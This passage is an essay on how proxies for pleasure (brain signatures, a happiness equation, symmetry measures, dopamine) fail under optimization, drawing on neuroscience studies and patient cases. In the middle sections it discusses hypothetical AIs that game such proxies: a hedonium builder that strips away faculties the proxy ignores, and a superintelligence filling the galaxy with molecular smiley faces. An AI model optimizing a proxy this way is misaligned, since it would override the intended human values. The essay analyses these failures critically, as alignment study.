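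An example with two imaginary places in the brain shows what this does to an optimizer. The first responds to pleasure plus arousal, and the second responds to arousal alone. Subtracting the second from the first isolates pleasure, so the ideal weights are 1 and −1. A state with pleasure and no change in arousal has the activity pattern (1, 0), which scores 0.71. Doubling the pleasure gives (2, 0), which has the same score. To reach a score of 1, the optimizer has to push the second place as far below its baseline as the first is above it. The extra score then comes from suppressing arousal, which the second weight was only meant to correct for.

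The real signature has many weights that could work like this. Kragel's team designed it to discount signals shared with pain, negative emotion and mental effort. Its weights are mostly positive in areas such as the ventral anterior insula and basolateral amygdala, and mostly negative in the middle and posterior insula, but most regions contain both. When the team replaced each weight with the average for its region, the signature no longer responded more to pleasure than to money, so that distinction depends on differences in weight within regions. To score 1, a brain would need activity to rise in some patches and fall in others a few millimetres away, in the right proportions across all 35,291 volumes.

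When Kragel and colleagues left out the regions that contain the supposed hedonic hotspots, the signature still separated pleasant from neutral drinks about as well, and it separated humorous from descriptive captions slightly better. An optimizer could therefore raise the score a long way by changing activity elsewhere in the brain, without much activity in the regions most likely to produce pleasure.

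Nobody knows what a brain in this state would feel, or whether a living brain could get into it. A score of 1 is more than seven times the highest average in the validation tests. Those tests compared ordinary drinks, jokes and small sums of money, and they can't distinguish a theory on which the extreme state is blissful from one on which it is a meaningless pattern of blood flow. Even extending the test results in a straight line gives no clear prediction, because a faint pattern that matches the weights scores as high as an intense one.

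### Driving neurons past their natural range

Experimenters can already push some neural responses beyond anything that natural stimuli produce. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, recorded from V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaque monkeys. They showed the monkeys ordinary images and used an artificial neural network to model how each recording site responded. They then adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to increase the model's predicted response at a target site. When the monkeys saw the finished images, the target sites fired about 40% more than they had for the most effective natural images.

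To a human, the images look like swirling, abstract textures. Whatever shapes these neurons help an animal recognize in ordinary life, the strongest stimulus contained no recognizable object.

The model also became less accurate, accounting for about 89% of the explainable variation in responses to natural images but only about 54% for the synthetic ones. This drop directly measures how a good predictor deteriorates outside its training range, although the model was still accurate enough to steer the neurons. Model insufficiency can thus be a matter of degree, and an optimizer may go some distance past the data and still achieve most of the intended effect.

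Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) did something similar with people in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. They scanned volunteers reading 1,000 varied sentences, trained a model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond, and searched a large body of text for sentences predicted to produce very strong or very weak responses. These sentences had the predicted effects in new volunteers. The sentences that produced the strongest responses tended to be surprising and somewhat odd in grammar or meaning. Someone who used activity in the language network as a proxy for good writing, and chose sentences to maximize it, would have ended up with strange prose.

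Neither experiment tried to produce pleasure, but the same method would apply to it. A researcher could train a model to predict a person's pleasure score from pictures or music, synthesize the stimuli with the highest predictions, and ask the person how they felt. If scores of 0.2 and 0.3 came with reports of greater pleasure, the signature would have passed a test outside its present range. We would then have data for part of the range where we now rely on an assumption, though still little evidence about a score of 1.

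### Maximizing the happiness equation

A formula for happiness is easier to push to its limit than a brain pattern, because one can do it on paper. The best-known formula comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain sum of money and a gamble while lying in a scanner. Every few choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. This equation described the ratings:

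Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) CR_*j* + *w*₂ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) EV_*j* + *w*₃ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) RPE_*j*

The sums run over every trial *j* up to the present one, *t*. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. If they chose the gamble, EV is its expected value, or average payoff. RPE is then the reward prediction error, the actual payoff minus EV. The number γ lies between 0 and 1, so older trials matter less. The remaining constants are each person's baseline and the weights on CR, EV and RPE.

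The equation explained roughly half of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. The team then released a points-based version of the game in a smartphone app, and the pattern held among 18,420 players. In both groups, happiness depended on recent expectations and whether results had exceeded them, not on how much a player had won overall. This is a strong and well-replicated result for research on feelings.

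For a gamble with expected value *E* and payoff *R*, the contribution to happiness on that trial is

*w*₂*E* + *w*₃(*R* − *E*) = *w*₃*R* − (*w*₃ − *w*₂)*E*.

The weights were positive on average, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected value. An optimizer therefore has two ways to raise the total.

It can increase *R*. This leads to a clear case of model insufficiency, because the equation is linear and has no upper limit. It predicts that a prize of a billion pounds will produce a million times the boost of a prize of a thousand. Rutledge's participants played for small sums, where a straight line is a reasonable approximation. They also gave their answers on a scale with a fixed minimum and maximum, so as prizes grow, the equation soon predicts ratings above the maximum.

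If prizes have a maximum, the optimizer can lower *E* instead. With illustrative weights of 0.4 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error, a prize of 10 contributes 4 if the player knew the win was coming. It contributes 8 if the player won it on a fair toss between gaining and losing 10, and 12 if the player was certain of losing 10. The optimizer's best policy is to make the player expect the worst possible loss, give them the best possible prize, and repeat this every trial. With γ at 0.6, the total settles at 30, compared with 10 for a player who always expects to win and does.

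But after a few wins, people would learn to stop expecting a loss. The optimizer would have to reset their expectations to the lowest level each time, perhaps by erasing their memory of every earlier win. In the experiment, by contrast, players saw the odds before they chose, and their expectations were roughly accurate. Nobody has tested the equation on a person who wins the jackpot every few seconds and is certain of ruin in between. The wins might feel wonderful, but the moments before them would presumably be dreadful, and the equation includes dread only as a modest negative term.

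The two strategies also depend on details that may not carry over to other tasks. Kragel and colleagues cite later work by Blain and Rutledge, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), as evidence that changes in mood go with prediction errors and are generally unrelated to the size of the reward. If so, the unlimited prizes would do nothing to improve mood. Maximizing two equations that both describe ordinary data well can thus lead to quite different extremes.

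### Symmetry and the inert state

The symmetry theory of valence is more ambitious than either of these, because its supporters offer it as an account of what pleasure is. *Principia Qualia* (Johnson, 2016) assumes that every conscious experience has, in principle, a mathematical object with the same structure, and proposes that the experience's pleasantness is that object's symmetry. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which Johnson co-founded, presents this on its page *Symmetry Theory of Valence* as a law of nature for all conscious systems, not just human brains.

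Johnson reaches the hypothesis more by elimination than by experiment. Pleasantness seems to be a simple property of a whole experience, so its mathematical counterpart should be simple and global too. Some of the supporting evidence comes from music, which can be intensely pleasant without any obvious benefit to survival. Pleasant music also tends to have an elegant geometric structure, and playing two favourite songs at once is worse than playing one.

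A symmetry is a transformation that leaves an object unchanged. A square has eight: four rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and four reflections. According to QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*, a summary of the book and its 2023 sequel, the standard measure would be the size of an object's symmetry group, the full set of such transformations. But nobody can yet construct the mathematical object for a real experience, and calculating the group's size for a large object might be impossible in practice.

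Researchers therefore need a substitute they can measure. Johnson suggests compressibility, since a symmetrical pattern repeats itself, so a computer can store it in less space. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson proposed a measure based on dissonance. It splits brain activity into the natural resonances of the brain's wiring, like splitting a chord into notes. It then compares the resonances in pairs and adds up the consonance, dissonance and noise they produce.

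All of these measures have maxima that are hard to accept as peaks of pleasure. Ten identical points, each connected to all the others, can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing the pattern of connections. Ten points with no connections have the same number of symmetries, so the size of the symmetry group can't distinguish a completely integrated system from a collection of separate parts. The most compressible recording of a brain is a flat line. Dissonance requires at least two resonances, so a brain with only one resonance, or with no activity, has no dissonance. A dead brain would therefore get the best possible score for low dissonance.

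The same problem appears in the theory's treatment of neutral experiences. QRI links pleasure to symmetry (a major chord), displeasure to antisymmetry (nails on a chalkboard) and neutral feelings to asymmetry (white noise). Silence is unchanged by more transformations than any of these sounds, so the theory would rate it at least as pleasant as the major chord. The same summary also observes that extremely pleasant and extremely unpleasant states both tend to contain little information, so a search for highly compressible states could find either.

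*A review of principia qualia*, posted on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry, arguing that Johnson's measures of valence "would straightforwardly be a bad idea to optimize". The reviewer compares them with the *dark room problem*. Some neuroscientists hold that brains work to minimize surprise, and the easiest way to do that is to sit in a dark room where nothing happens. The reviewer argues partly that an interesting life is worth more than a simple one, which is an objection to maximizing pleasure of any kind. A separate problem is that an inert state may contain no pleasure to make up for losing the interesting life.

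#### The defenders' reply

Gómez-Emilsson (2021), in *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence*, accepts part of the dark-room objection but denies that it is a problem. He argues that pleasure depends on the regularity of the inner state, not of the stimulus. On his account, a dark room is unpleasant at first because people don't expect to be in one, and the resulting prediction errors create dissonance. A metronome is boring because attention wanders from it. He claims that with enough concentration, a single tone or complete silence can be blissful. He cites the *jhanas*, states of deep absorption that Buddhist meditators describe as both extremely simple and extremely pleasant, and an EEG study that found smoothly repeating brain activity during them.

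This is a good answer to the dark room. Meditators' reports are evidence that an experience can be both very simple and very good, which many people would not have guessed. But a meditator is awake and has a very active brain. The jhanas are more uniform than ordinary experience, but they leave open what a completely uniform state would feel like, if it felt like anything.

The theory's supporters have two replies to the case of the inert state. First, Gómez-Emilsson claims that patterns with high energy and high harmony will always feel good, and a corpse or a crystal at rest has the harmony but not the energy. Second, they say the theory applies only to conscious systems. If a crystal has no experience, no mathematical object represents its experience, and the symmetry of its atoms is irrelevant. Johnson builds this restriction into his test. He predicts that more pleasant brain states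 should be more compressible once the researcher has controlled for the degree of consciousness.

These replies defend the theory but not the proxy, because an optimizer can measure only the symmetry of brain activity or hardware, not the symmetry of an experience. Inert matter has plenty of physical symmetry. Johnson assumes that symmetry in a brain's activity roughly implies symmetry in the corresponding experience, and vice versa. This may be true among waking human brains, but it has to fail somewhere between a waking brain and a crystal, and a search for maximum symmetry moves toward the crystal.

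To stop the search, the optimizer also needs a measure of consciousness. QRI holds that no one can construct the mathematical object before working out, among other things, which physical processes are conscious and where one mind ends and another begins. The most developed candidate is Φ (phi), from integrated information theory, which is meant to measure how far a system's parts form a unified whole. *A review of principia qualia* recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the formula for Φ to a simple mathematical structure called an expander graph and found that it would be far more conscious than a human brain. Most people take this as a sign that Φ also fails at the extreme. An optimizer with both measures would look for a system that scores well on both, and both scores could be wrong.

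The two measures also conflict. Supporters of the symmetry theory accept that Φ drops quickly as a system approaches perfect symmetry, because a perfectly symmetrical system has no room for the complexity that Φ requires. The best state must therefore be a compromise, which depends on how the optimizer combines the two measures. If it maximizes their product, it gets one answer. It gets another if it sets a minimum Φ and then maximizes symmetry, because it will then build systems that only just meet the minimum. The hypothesis that pleasantness is symmetry doesn't determine which rule is right.

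Some of the theory's predictions can be tested well short of these extremes. Johnson proposes stimulating the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, with weak magnetic pulses at harmonically related frequencies such as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hertz. This should feel significantly better than slightly detuned frequencies such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98, 6.02 and 7.99 hertz. Gómez-Emilsson predicts that creating large-scale harmony in a brain whose pleasure centres are inhibited will still feel good, and that activating those centres while preventing the harmony will not. A positive result would show that, in people who can report what they feel, symmetry predicts pleasure better than its rivals do. That would make the theory a much better guide, but it would still have been tested only on living, conscious brains.

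### Pleasure per joule

So far the optimizer has sought the highest reading, regardless of the resources used. A builder of hedonium wants the most pleasure from a limited supply of matter and energy, and so maximizes the reading per unit of resources. This gives the optimizer a second reason to favour extreme states, and it is why the AI in Bostrom's account leaves out every faculty that its definition of pleasure does not require.

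Suppose one part of a simulated brain uses 1% of the energy and contributes nothing to the proxy. Removing it raises the proxy's yield per unit of energy by about 1%. The optimizer will remove it for that gain even if the rest of the system can't feel anything without it, because the proxy doesn't measure that loss.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. A system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. When resources are scarce, that extreme is usually zero.

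| Proxy | Cheapest way to get a high reading | What the optimizer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure signature | A very faint pattern in proportion to the weights | Strong activity, the rest of the brain and, if the program accepts any 35,291 numbers, the neurons |
| Happiness equation | A loop that sets the expectation to its minimum and the reward to its maximum | Money, memory, choices and a player |
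| Low dissonance | One resonance, or none | Almost all activity |

Kragel's team had good reasons to make the signature's score ignore the overall strength of a scan, since strength varies between scanners and studies. But if an optimizer maximizes score per joule, this choice makes strength wasteful, because it uses energy without raising the score. The happiness equation fits in a few lines of code, and a cheap computer could run it millions of times a second. When the proxy is low dissonance, score per joule has no upper limit, because a system can keep its perfect score while its energy use falls towards zero.

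Whether anything valuable disappears depends on what pleasure requires. People can enjoy a warm bath without using language, planning or much memory, so a mind with far fewer abilities than a human one might still feel pleasure, and removing the unused machinery would be a gain. But an experience is presumably somebody's experience. Johnson's argument treats pleasantness as a property of a whole experience, which suggests that it can't be produced on its own. If pleasure needs a subject and the proxy does not measure whether there is one, maximizing the proxy favors removing the subject to save resources.

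Researchers could look for such a loss by suppressing one faculty at a time in a human volunteer and asking what had changed. This method would stop working once they reached the faculties that people need to answer the question.

#### The exchange about smiling faces

An early argument about this kind of stripping concerned a much cruder proxy. In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving future AIs an innate love of humanity. Researchers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

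Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008, circulated earlier in draft) that a machine that learned its values from pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces if it later became able to rearrange matter as it liked. Each would satisfy the learned criterion and use far less material than a person.

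Hibbard thought this was unfair because it wrongly assumed a poor implementation of the idea. He answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions better than humans do, and something that any person can tell from a real smile would certainly not fool them.

In the essay *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smile from a human one, but asked whether its values would exclude the molecular one. The training pictures show happy and unhappy people but no molecular smiles. Many different rules sort those pictures correctly, and some of them would also count molecular smiles as happy. The right rule looks obvious to humans only because they already care about the person behind the face.

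Later experiments with image classifiers support Yudkowsky's point about untested cases. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a well-trained classifier would assign to a chosen category with near-total confidence. Many of these images looked to people like static or abstract patterns. Although the classifier performed very well on photographs, its confidence was almost useless as a measure of accuracy on images so unlike them. Hibbard could fairly reply that these networks were much worse at recognition than the machines he had in mind, and training on the fooling images can make a classifier harder to fool.

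More training of that sort would help with smiles, because people can look at a molecular smiley face and label it a mistake. The same training for pleasure would require people to label whether a stripped-down system that scores highly feels any pleasure, and no one knows how to do that.

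## Causal failure: driving reward circuits that produce wanting instead of pleasure

A proxy for pleasure can fail even at an ordinary reading if the optimizer produces that reading in a way that doesn't also produce pleasure. In causal failure, the optimizer changes a brain to raise the reading, and whether pleasure also rises depends on how the two are causally related.

### One correlation, several causal diagrams

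Suppose moments when a brain releases a lot of dopamine are usually pleasant. Dopamine may cause the pleasure, pleasure may cause the dopamine release, or something else, such as the taste of sugar, may cause both. Adding dopamine will increase pleasure only if dopamine causes the pleasure.

In an invented example, the size of a reward affects both dopamine release and pleasure. Reward size varies across the moments of a life, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Dopamine release equals reward size plus random noise, and pleasure equals reward size plus separate random noise. If each kind of noise has a variance of 0.25 and everything is normally distributed, dopamine and pleasure have a correlation of 0.8. An optimizer can reach a dopamine reading of 3 in several ways.

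| What the optimizer does | Average dopamine | Average pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Picks natural moments when dopamine is at 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Gives a reward of size 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Injects dopamine until it reaches 3 | 3 | 0 |

If dopamine caused the pleasure, the injection could have raised average pleasure to 2.4, the same as in the natural moments. Both diagrams fit the same record of undisturbed moments.

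Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failure into three subtypes, according to where the optimizer intervenes. In a *shared cause intervention*, it acts on something that causes both the proxy and the goal. Their example is a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but they become less closely related because the students no longer differ much in a skill that affects both. Similarly, an optimizer of pleasure might give everyone an equally large reward. Dopamine and pleasure would both rise, as in the second row of the table, but only the noise would still vary from person to person, so the correlation would fall from 0.8 to zero. Selecting the people with the most dopamine afterwards would therefore bring no further gain in pleasure.

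In an *intermediary intervention*, the optimizer acts on a link in the chain that leads from the goal to the proxy. When someone fills in a questionnaire, the chain is

felt pleasure → judgement of how it compares → number on the form.

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, point out that two people may rate the same stimulus differently if one of them has felt a wider range of intensities, including the pain of childbirth. An optimizer could therefore raise people's ratings by changing what they compare their experience with, without changing the experience itself.

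*Metric manipulation* means setting the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. An experimenter can do this with fMRI by changing blood flow. For example, breathing air with extra carbon dioxide widens the brain's blood vessels, which changes the signal even if the neurons behave much as before. Because the pleasure signature scores the pattern of a scan, an optimizer would have to change blood flow more in some places than in others to raise the score, but it would not have to make anyone feel better.

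Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal failure can happen even without a mistake about how the system works. Someone could model the wind in a valley accurately, then make the model wrong by building so many windmills that the wind slows down. In the history of pleasure research, however, the failure came from a mistaken causal diagram.

### How dopamine came to stand for pleasure

The search for a pleasure circuit began by accident, while James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, were trying to repeat experiments in which rats avoided whatever they had been doing when a current switched on in their brains. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) recounts that Olds gave a rat quarter-second bursts of current in an open space and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one.

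Some rats that could electrically stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever did so more than 1,000 times an hour, according to Kringelbach and Berridge's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* in Scientific American. Some also chose the current over food. Olds and Milner (1954) described the effect cautiously in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, since positive reinforcement means only that an animal does more of whatever produces the stimulus. Two years later, Olds wrote about "pleasure centers in the brain".

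Many of the electrodes lay along a pathway that carries dopamine from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain. In 1980 the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine junctions are where sensory signals are "translated into the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria or 'yumminess'". On this view, pleasure rises and falls with dopamine.

Wise drew the idea from good evidence, which Liggins and colleagues (2012) review in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*. Drugs that block dopamine receptors had weakened the high that stimulant users got from amphetamine, and had produced what doctors called psychic indifference in people with schizophrenia. Long treatment with high doses of L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, had made some people with bipolar disorder mildly manic. Animals with less dopamine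 activity also worked less for food, drugs and brain stimulation. Low doses of the blocking drugs made them press the lever more, so they were not simply too weak to press it.

The animal results, though, rely on measuring how hard an animal works for a reward. An animal will stop working if it no longer enjoys the reward, or if it enjoys the reward as much as ever but has no urge to get it. In ordinary life, enjoyment and the urge usually go together, so most researchers saw no need to measure them separately.

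Both pioneers later had doubts. In his last publication, in 1977, Olds said it was still unanswered whether the stimulated sites had anything in common, such as pleasure. By the mid-1990s Wise no longer believed that the pleasure people feel is proportional to the dopamine in their brains. In 2008 he wrote that pleasure "is not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations".

### Taking dopamine away

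The experiments that changed the field used a measure of 'liking' that doesn't require an animal to seek anything. Human infants lick their lips at a sweet taste, and gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. Apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. A researcher can run a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, whether or not the rat wants it, then film the rat's face and count the reactions.

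Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed in the dopamine theory until their results forced them to change their minds in the late 1980s. In *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), they used the test on rats whose dopamine neurons they had destroyed with a toxin. Robinson and Berridge (2024) report in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that, in this line of work, rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the nearby dorsal striatum never ate or drank voluntarily, and would have starved without nursing. Yet they licked their lips at a sweet solution as much as normal rats did.

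Two further results suggest that lip-licking depends on how the animal's brain evaluates the taste and isn't just a reflex. After the researchers had trained the rats to associate the sweet taste with illness, the rats gaped and shook their heads at it. When the rats received a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine, they showed more 'liking' for a different sweet taste. The reactions could therefore become more negative or more positive with almost no dopamine in these areas.

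Since 'liking' need not be conscious, the rat experiments can't show that felt pleasure survived too. Human studies provide better evidence of that. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients often become apathetic about rewards. But several studies found that they rate the taste of sugar, or of chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, as highly as healthy people do. Berridge and Kringelbach also cite experiments in which drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people wanted cocaine but not how much pleasure they said it gave them.

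These findings are weaker evidence than the rat lesions in one respect, because Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine unevenly and no ethical experiment could reduce a person's dopamine to 1% of normal. The early reports that dopamine blockers dulled the amphetamine high also conflict with these findings, although a later study found that a high dose of the blocker pimozide left healthy volunteers' euphoria intact. Still, people with very different amounts of working dopamine give a milkshake the same ratings, which makes it hard to maintain that dopamine produces the pleasure of drinking it.

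The case against dopamine as a target also needs experiments that raise dopamine, because a chemical can be unnecessary for ordinary pleasure and still produce extra pleasure when someone supplies more of it. The opioid hotspot in the nucleus accumbens seems to work like this, since stimulating it increases 'liking' but damaging it leaves 'liking' normal.

### Adding dopamine

In one such experiment, geneticists engineered mice without the protein that clears dopamine after neurons release it, so their brains always had unusually high dopamine levels. The mice ran faster towards sweet rewards than normal mice, but licked their lips no more often when they got there, and if anything less often. Injecting amphetamine into a rat's nucleus accumbens, which makes neurons there release dopamine, also made the rat work harder for sugar without liking it more.

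Electrode experiments separated wanting from pleasure even more strikingly. Current in the lateral hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, makes some rats eat as soon as it comes on. Electrodes in this region are also classic pleasure electrodes. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every animal that ate under stimulation also stimulated itself at a high rate, so the feeding and reward systems seemed to occupy the same place. A natural explanation was that the current made food taste better.

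Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this in 1991. With the current on, their rats ate at least four times as much as normal. The researchers then put sweet solutions into the rats' mouths and counted their reactions. The current did not increase 'liking', and some rats gaped and shook their heads as if the sugar were bitter. An observer who judged pleasure by the amount eaten would have wrongly concluded that the current made the food more enjoyable.

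The experiment shows that the current did not make food more pleasant, but the current might still have felt good in itself. Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge this possibility, which is hard to test in animals that can't describe what they feel.

Studies in people support the same conclusion as those in mice and rats. Liggins and colleagues gave L-DOPA to healthy volunteers, and it did not improve their mood. When people take amphetamine, the size of the resulting dopamine surge correlates much more closely with how much they say they want the drug than with how much they say they like it. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine develop compulsions to gamble, shop or watch pornography, but typically do not report intense pleasure from these activities.

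Berridge and his colleagues also call 'wanting' *incentive salience*, because it makes a reward, or a cue that predicts it, attractive and hard to ignore. On their theory, dopamine produces 'wanting', and other brain chemicals produce 'liking'. A good meal is normally a shared cause of both, like the size of the reward in the invented example. An optimizer that raises dopamine directly increases 'wanting' without increasing 'liking'.

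### Patient B-19

The most famous human case comes from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University who began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. One of them, whom Heath called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy, depression and a history of drug use. Heath was partly trying to change the man's sexual orientation, which doctors now recognize as unethical.

Heath gave B-19 a box with buttons that sent current to different electrodes. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's 1972 account of what followed. B-19 stimulated his septal region (which for Heath included the nucleus accumbens and several neighbouring areas) 1,200 times in one session, 1,500 in another and 900 in a third. The 1,500 presses took three hours, or about one press every seven seconds. He protested each time the staff took the box away.

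His presses and protests show that he wanted the current, but they are poor evidence that he enjoyed it, because people will work for a drug that gives them no pleasure. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more often, but insisted that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they were sampling them equally.

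However, Heath also wrote that B-19 reported feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, along with sexual arousal. Kringelbach and Berridge doubt this account, noting that Heath never quotes his patient as saying that the current felt good, and that the current made him want sex more instead of replacing it. They think the electrode gave B-19 a strong desire for more stimulation, which Heath mistook for bliss.

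Their reading claims more than the record supports. The abstract of *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) lists pleasure and euphoria among the states that the patient "subjectively reported". The web page *Robert Heath* quotes a stronger passage from the same paper, about "almost overwhelming euphoria and elation". The lack of a direct quotation from the patient may reflect only how psychiatrists wrote case reports in 1972.

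However, every report of B-19's feelings comes from an investigator who expected to find pleasure. Valenstein, who later ran the feeding experiment with Berridge, accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data. The current may also have temporarily relieved B-19's depression, and someone might well describe such sudden relief as pleasure.

In *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for seventeen weeks, with a counter that recorded how often he used each electrode. He most often used one in the septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach it. This sounds like some pleasure mixed with a great deal of unsatisfied desire, and a count of his presses would not distinguish the two.

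### Electrodes that nobody noticed

More recent patients have answered standard questions about how stimulation feels. *Deep Brain Stimulation to Reward Circuitry Alleviates Anhedonia in Refractory Major Depression* (Schlaepfer, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) describes three people with severe depression that drugs, psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy had failed to relieve. The team implanted electrodes in the nucleus accumbens and varied the voltage without telling the patients or the raters.

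All three patients scored 0 on a 0-to-16 scale of euphoria and well-being, whether the current was on or off, and none of them could tell when it was on. Yet within a minute of the first stimulation, one man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its famous cathedral. He planned to go, and went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed twelve years earlier, before her depression began.

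The patients' depression scores improved too. On the Hamilton scale, where higher scores are worse, their average fell from 33.7 to 19.7 after a week of stimulation, then rose to 29.3 after a week without it. An optimizer using this scale as its proxy would have counted the treatment as a large success, even though no patient reported euphoria.

That gap partly reflects how psychiatrists define *anhedonia*. Most definitions describe it as an inability to feel pleasure, but Schlaepfer's team also describes it as a lack of reward-motivated behaviour. A patient who starts making plans has become less anhedonic in the second sense, whether or not the plans bring pleasure. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports no significant improvement on the individual questions closest to anhedonia, including one on the inability to feel.

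A study of three patients, two of them identical twins, can't establish much. People this depressed may have been unable to feel euphoric under any treatment, and a scale from addiction research might miss a modest lift in mood. The patients also had no button, so we don't know whether they would have stimulated themselves as B-19 did. The woman expected bowling to be "quite pleasurable", and perhaps looking forward to it was already pleasant. But the results fit the idea that the current increased motivation and did little for pleasure, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the accumbens is a pleasure centre that any current will switch on. The lack of euphoria isn't a limit of electrodes in general, because stimulating other sites has produced bliss in some patients.

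Results have since been mixed in a larger group of patients treated with accumbens stimulation. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*, a 2025 review, gives a response rate of 45% after a year and a remission rate of 9%.

### Why some researchers still link dopamine to pleasure

The most obvious objection to the 'wanting' theory is that cocaine raises dopamine and people take it because it feels wonderful. Berridge and Kringelbach offer two explanations.

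One explanation is that users partly mistake 'wanting' for pleasure. When dopamine makes everything around them seem more attractive and worth pursuing, they may feel euphoric about the world without enjoying anything in it more. This is only partly plausible, because although people can misjudge why they feel good or misremember it later, it is less clear that they can feel euphoric and be wrong that the experience is pleasant at the time.

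The other explanation is that cocaine and amphetamine also make the brain release its own opioids, and the opioids produce the pleasure. Researchers have measured such a release in people after amphetamine. This explanation is easier to test, since blocking the opioids should remove much of the euphoria and leave the craving. If a surge of dopamine triggers the opioid release, the older theory is partly right, because dopamine does cause pleasure indirectly in those conditions. An optimizer could then produce some pleasure by raising dopamine, for as long as the opioid system kept responding.

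Berridge and Kringelbach think the response may not last. With repeated use of a drug, the dopamine system can become more sensitive while the opioid system adapts and responds less, so 'wanting' grows as 'liking' shrinks. Dopamine would look like a good proxy in a short trial, and the failure would appear only later, when someone craves a drug they no longer enjoy.

The philosopher Laura Sizer argues in *The Two Facets of Pleasure* (2013) that the word "pleasure" covers two interacting brain systems, one behind excited engagement in an activity and the other behind contentment when it is over. If she is right, the eagerness that comes with dopamine may itself be a kind of pleasure, and a taste test would miss it. Eager anticipation can feel good, but the same motivational state can also be frustrating. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a woman whose doctors stimulated her subthalamic nucleus,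 another deep brain site. She became infatuated with two neurologists and went on shopping binges, and then, as stimulation continued, grew tense, hostile and convinced that her sons were plotting against her. Raising motivation can make someone feel better or worse, so an optimizer can't rely on it to make people feel better, even if eagerness counts as pleasure.

Opinion on whether dopamine causes pleasure has changed a lot since 1980, but researchers still disagree. Robinson and Berridge judge that neuroscientists who study emotion have mostly given up the view that it does. But they originated the rival theory, so they are not neutral, and they quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if a weaker dopamine response dulls pleasure. *Our evolved unique pleasure circuit makes humans different from apes* calls for re-examining the animal data that separate pleasure from incentive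 salience, partly because a rat's reaction to sugar may not represent the many kinds of pleasure people feel, such as pleasure in helping their community.

*Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, a 2024 review, lists pleasure as one of five proposed roles for dopamine, which are not mutually exclusive, and describes positive reinforcement as the best established. The 1954 paper used the same cautious term in its title. Reinforcement refers to behaviour, so accepting that it occurs doesn't require any view about feelings.

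Doctors still try to treat anhedonia by increasing dopamine. *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression*, a 2025 review of human and animal studies, reports that mice on such drugs show a stronger preference for sugar water over plain water, and interprets this as greater sensitivity to reward. But the test measures what a mouse chooses to drink, and the mice engineered to have too much dopamine also pursued sugar more eagerly without liking it more. The drugs may well help patients who have lost all motivation, but finding out whether they also restore enjoyment requires a separate measurement.

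The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls accepts that motivation and enjoyment can separate, but doubts that they often do so naturally. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he treats both as responses to the same rewards. We are motivated while we anticipate a reward and feel an emotion when it arrives. On this account, they separate mainly when someone artificially interferes with dopamine.

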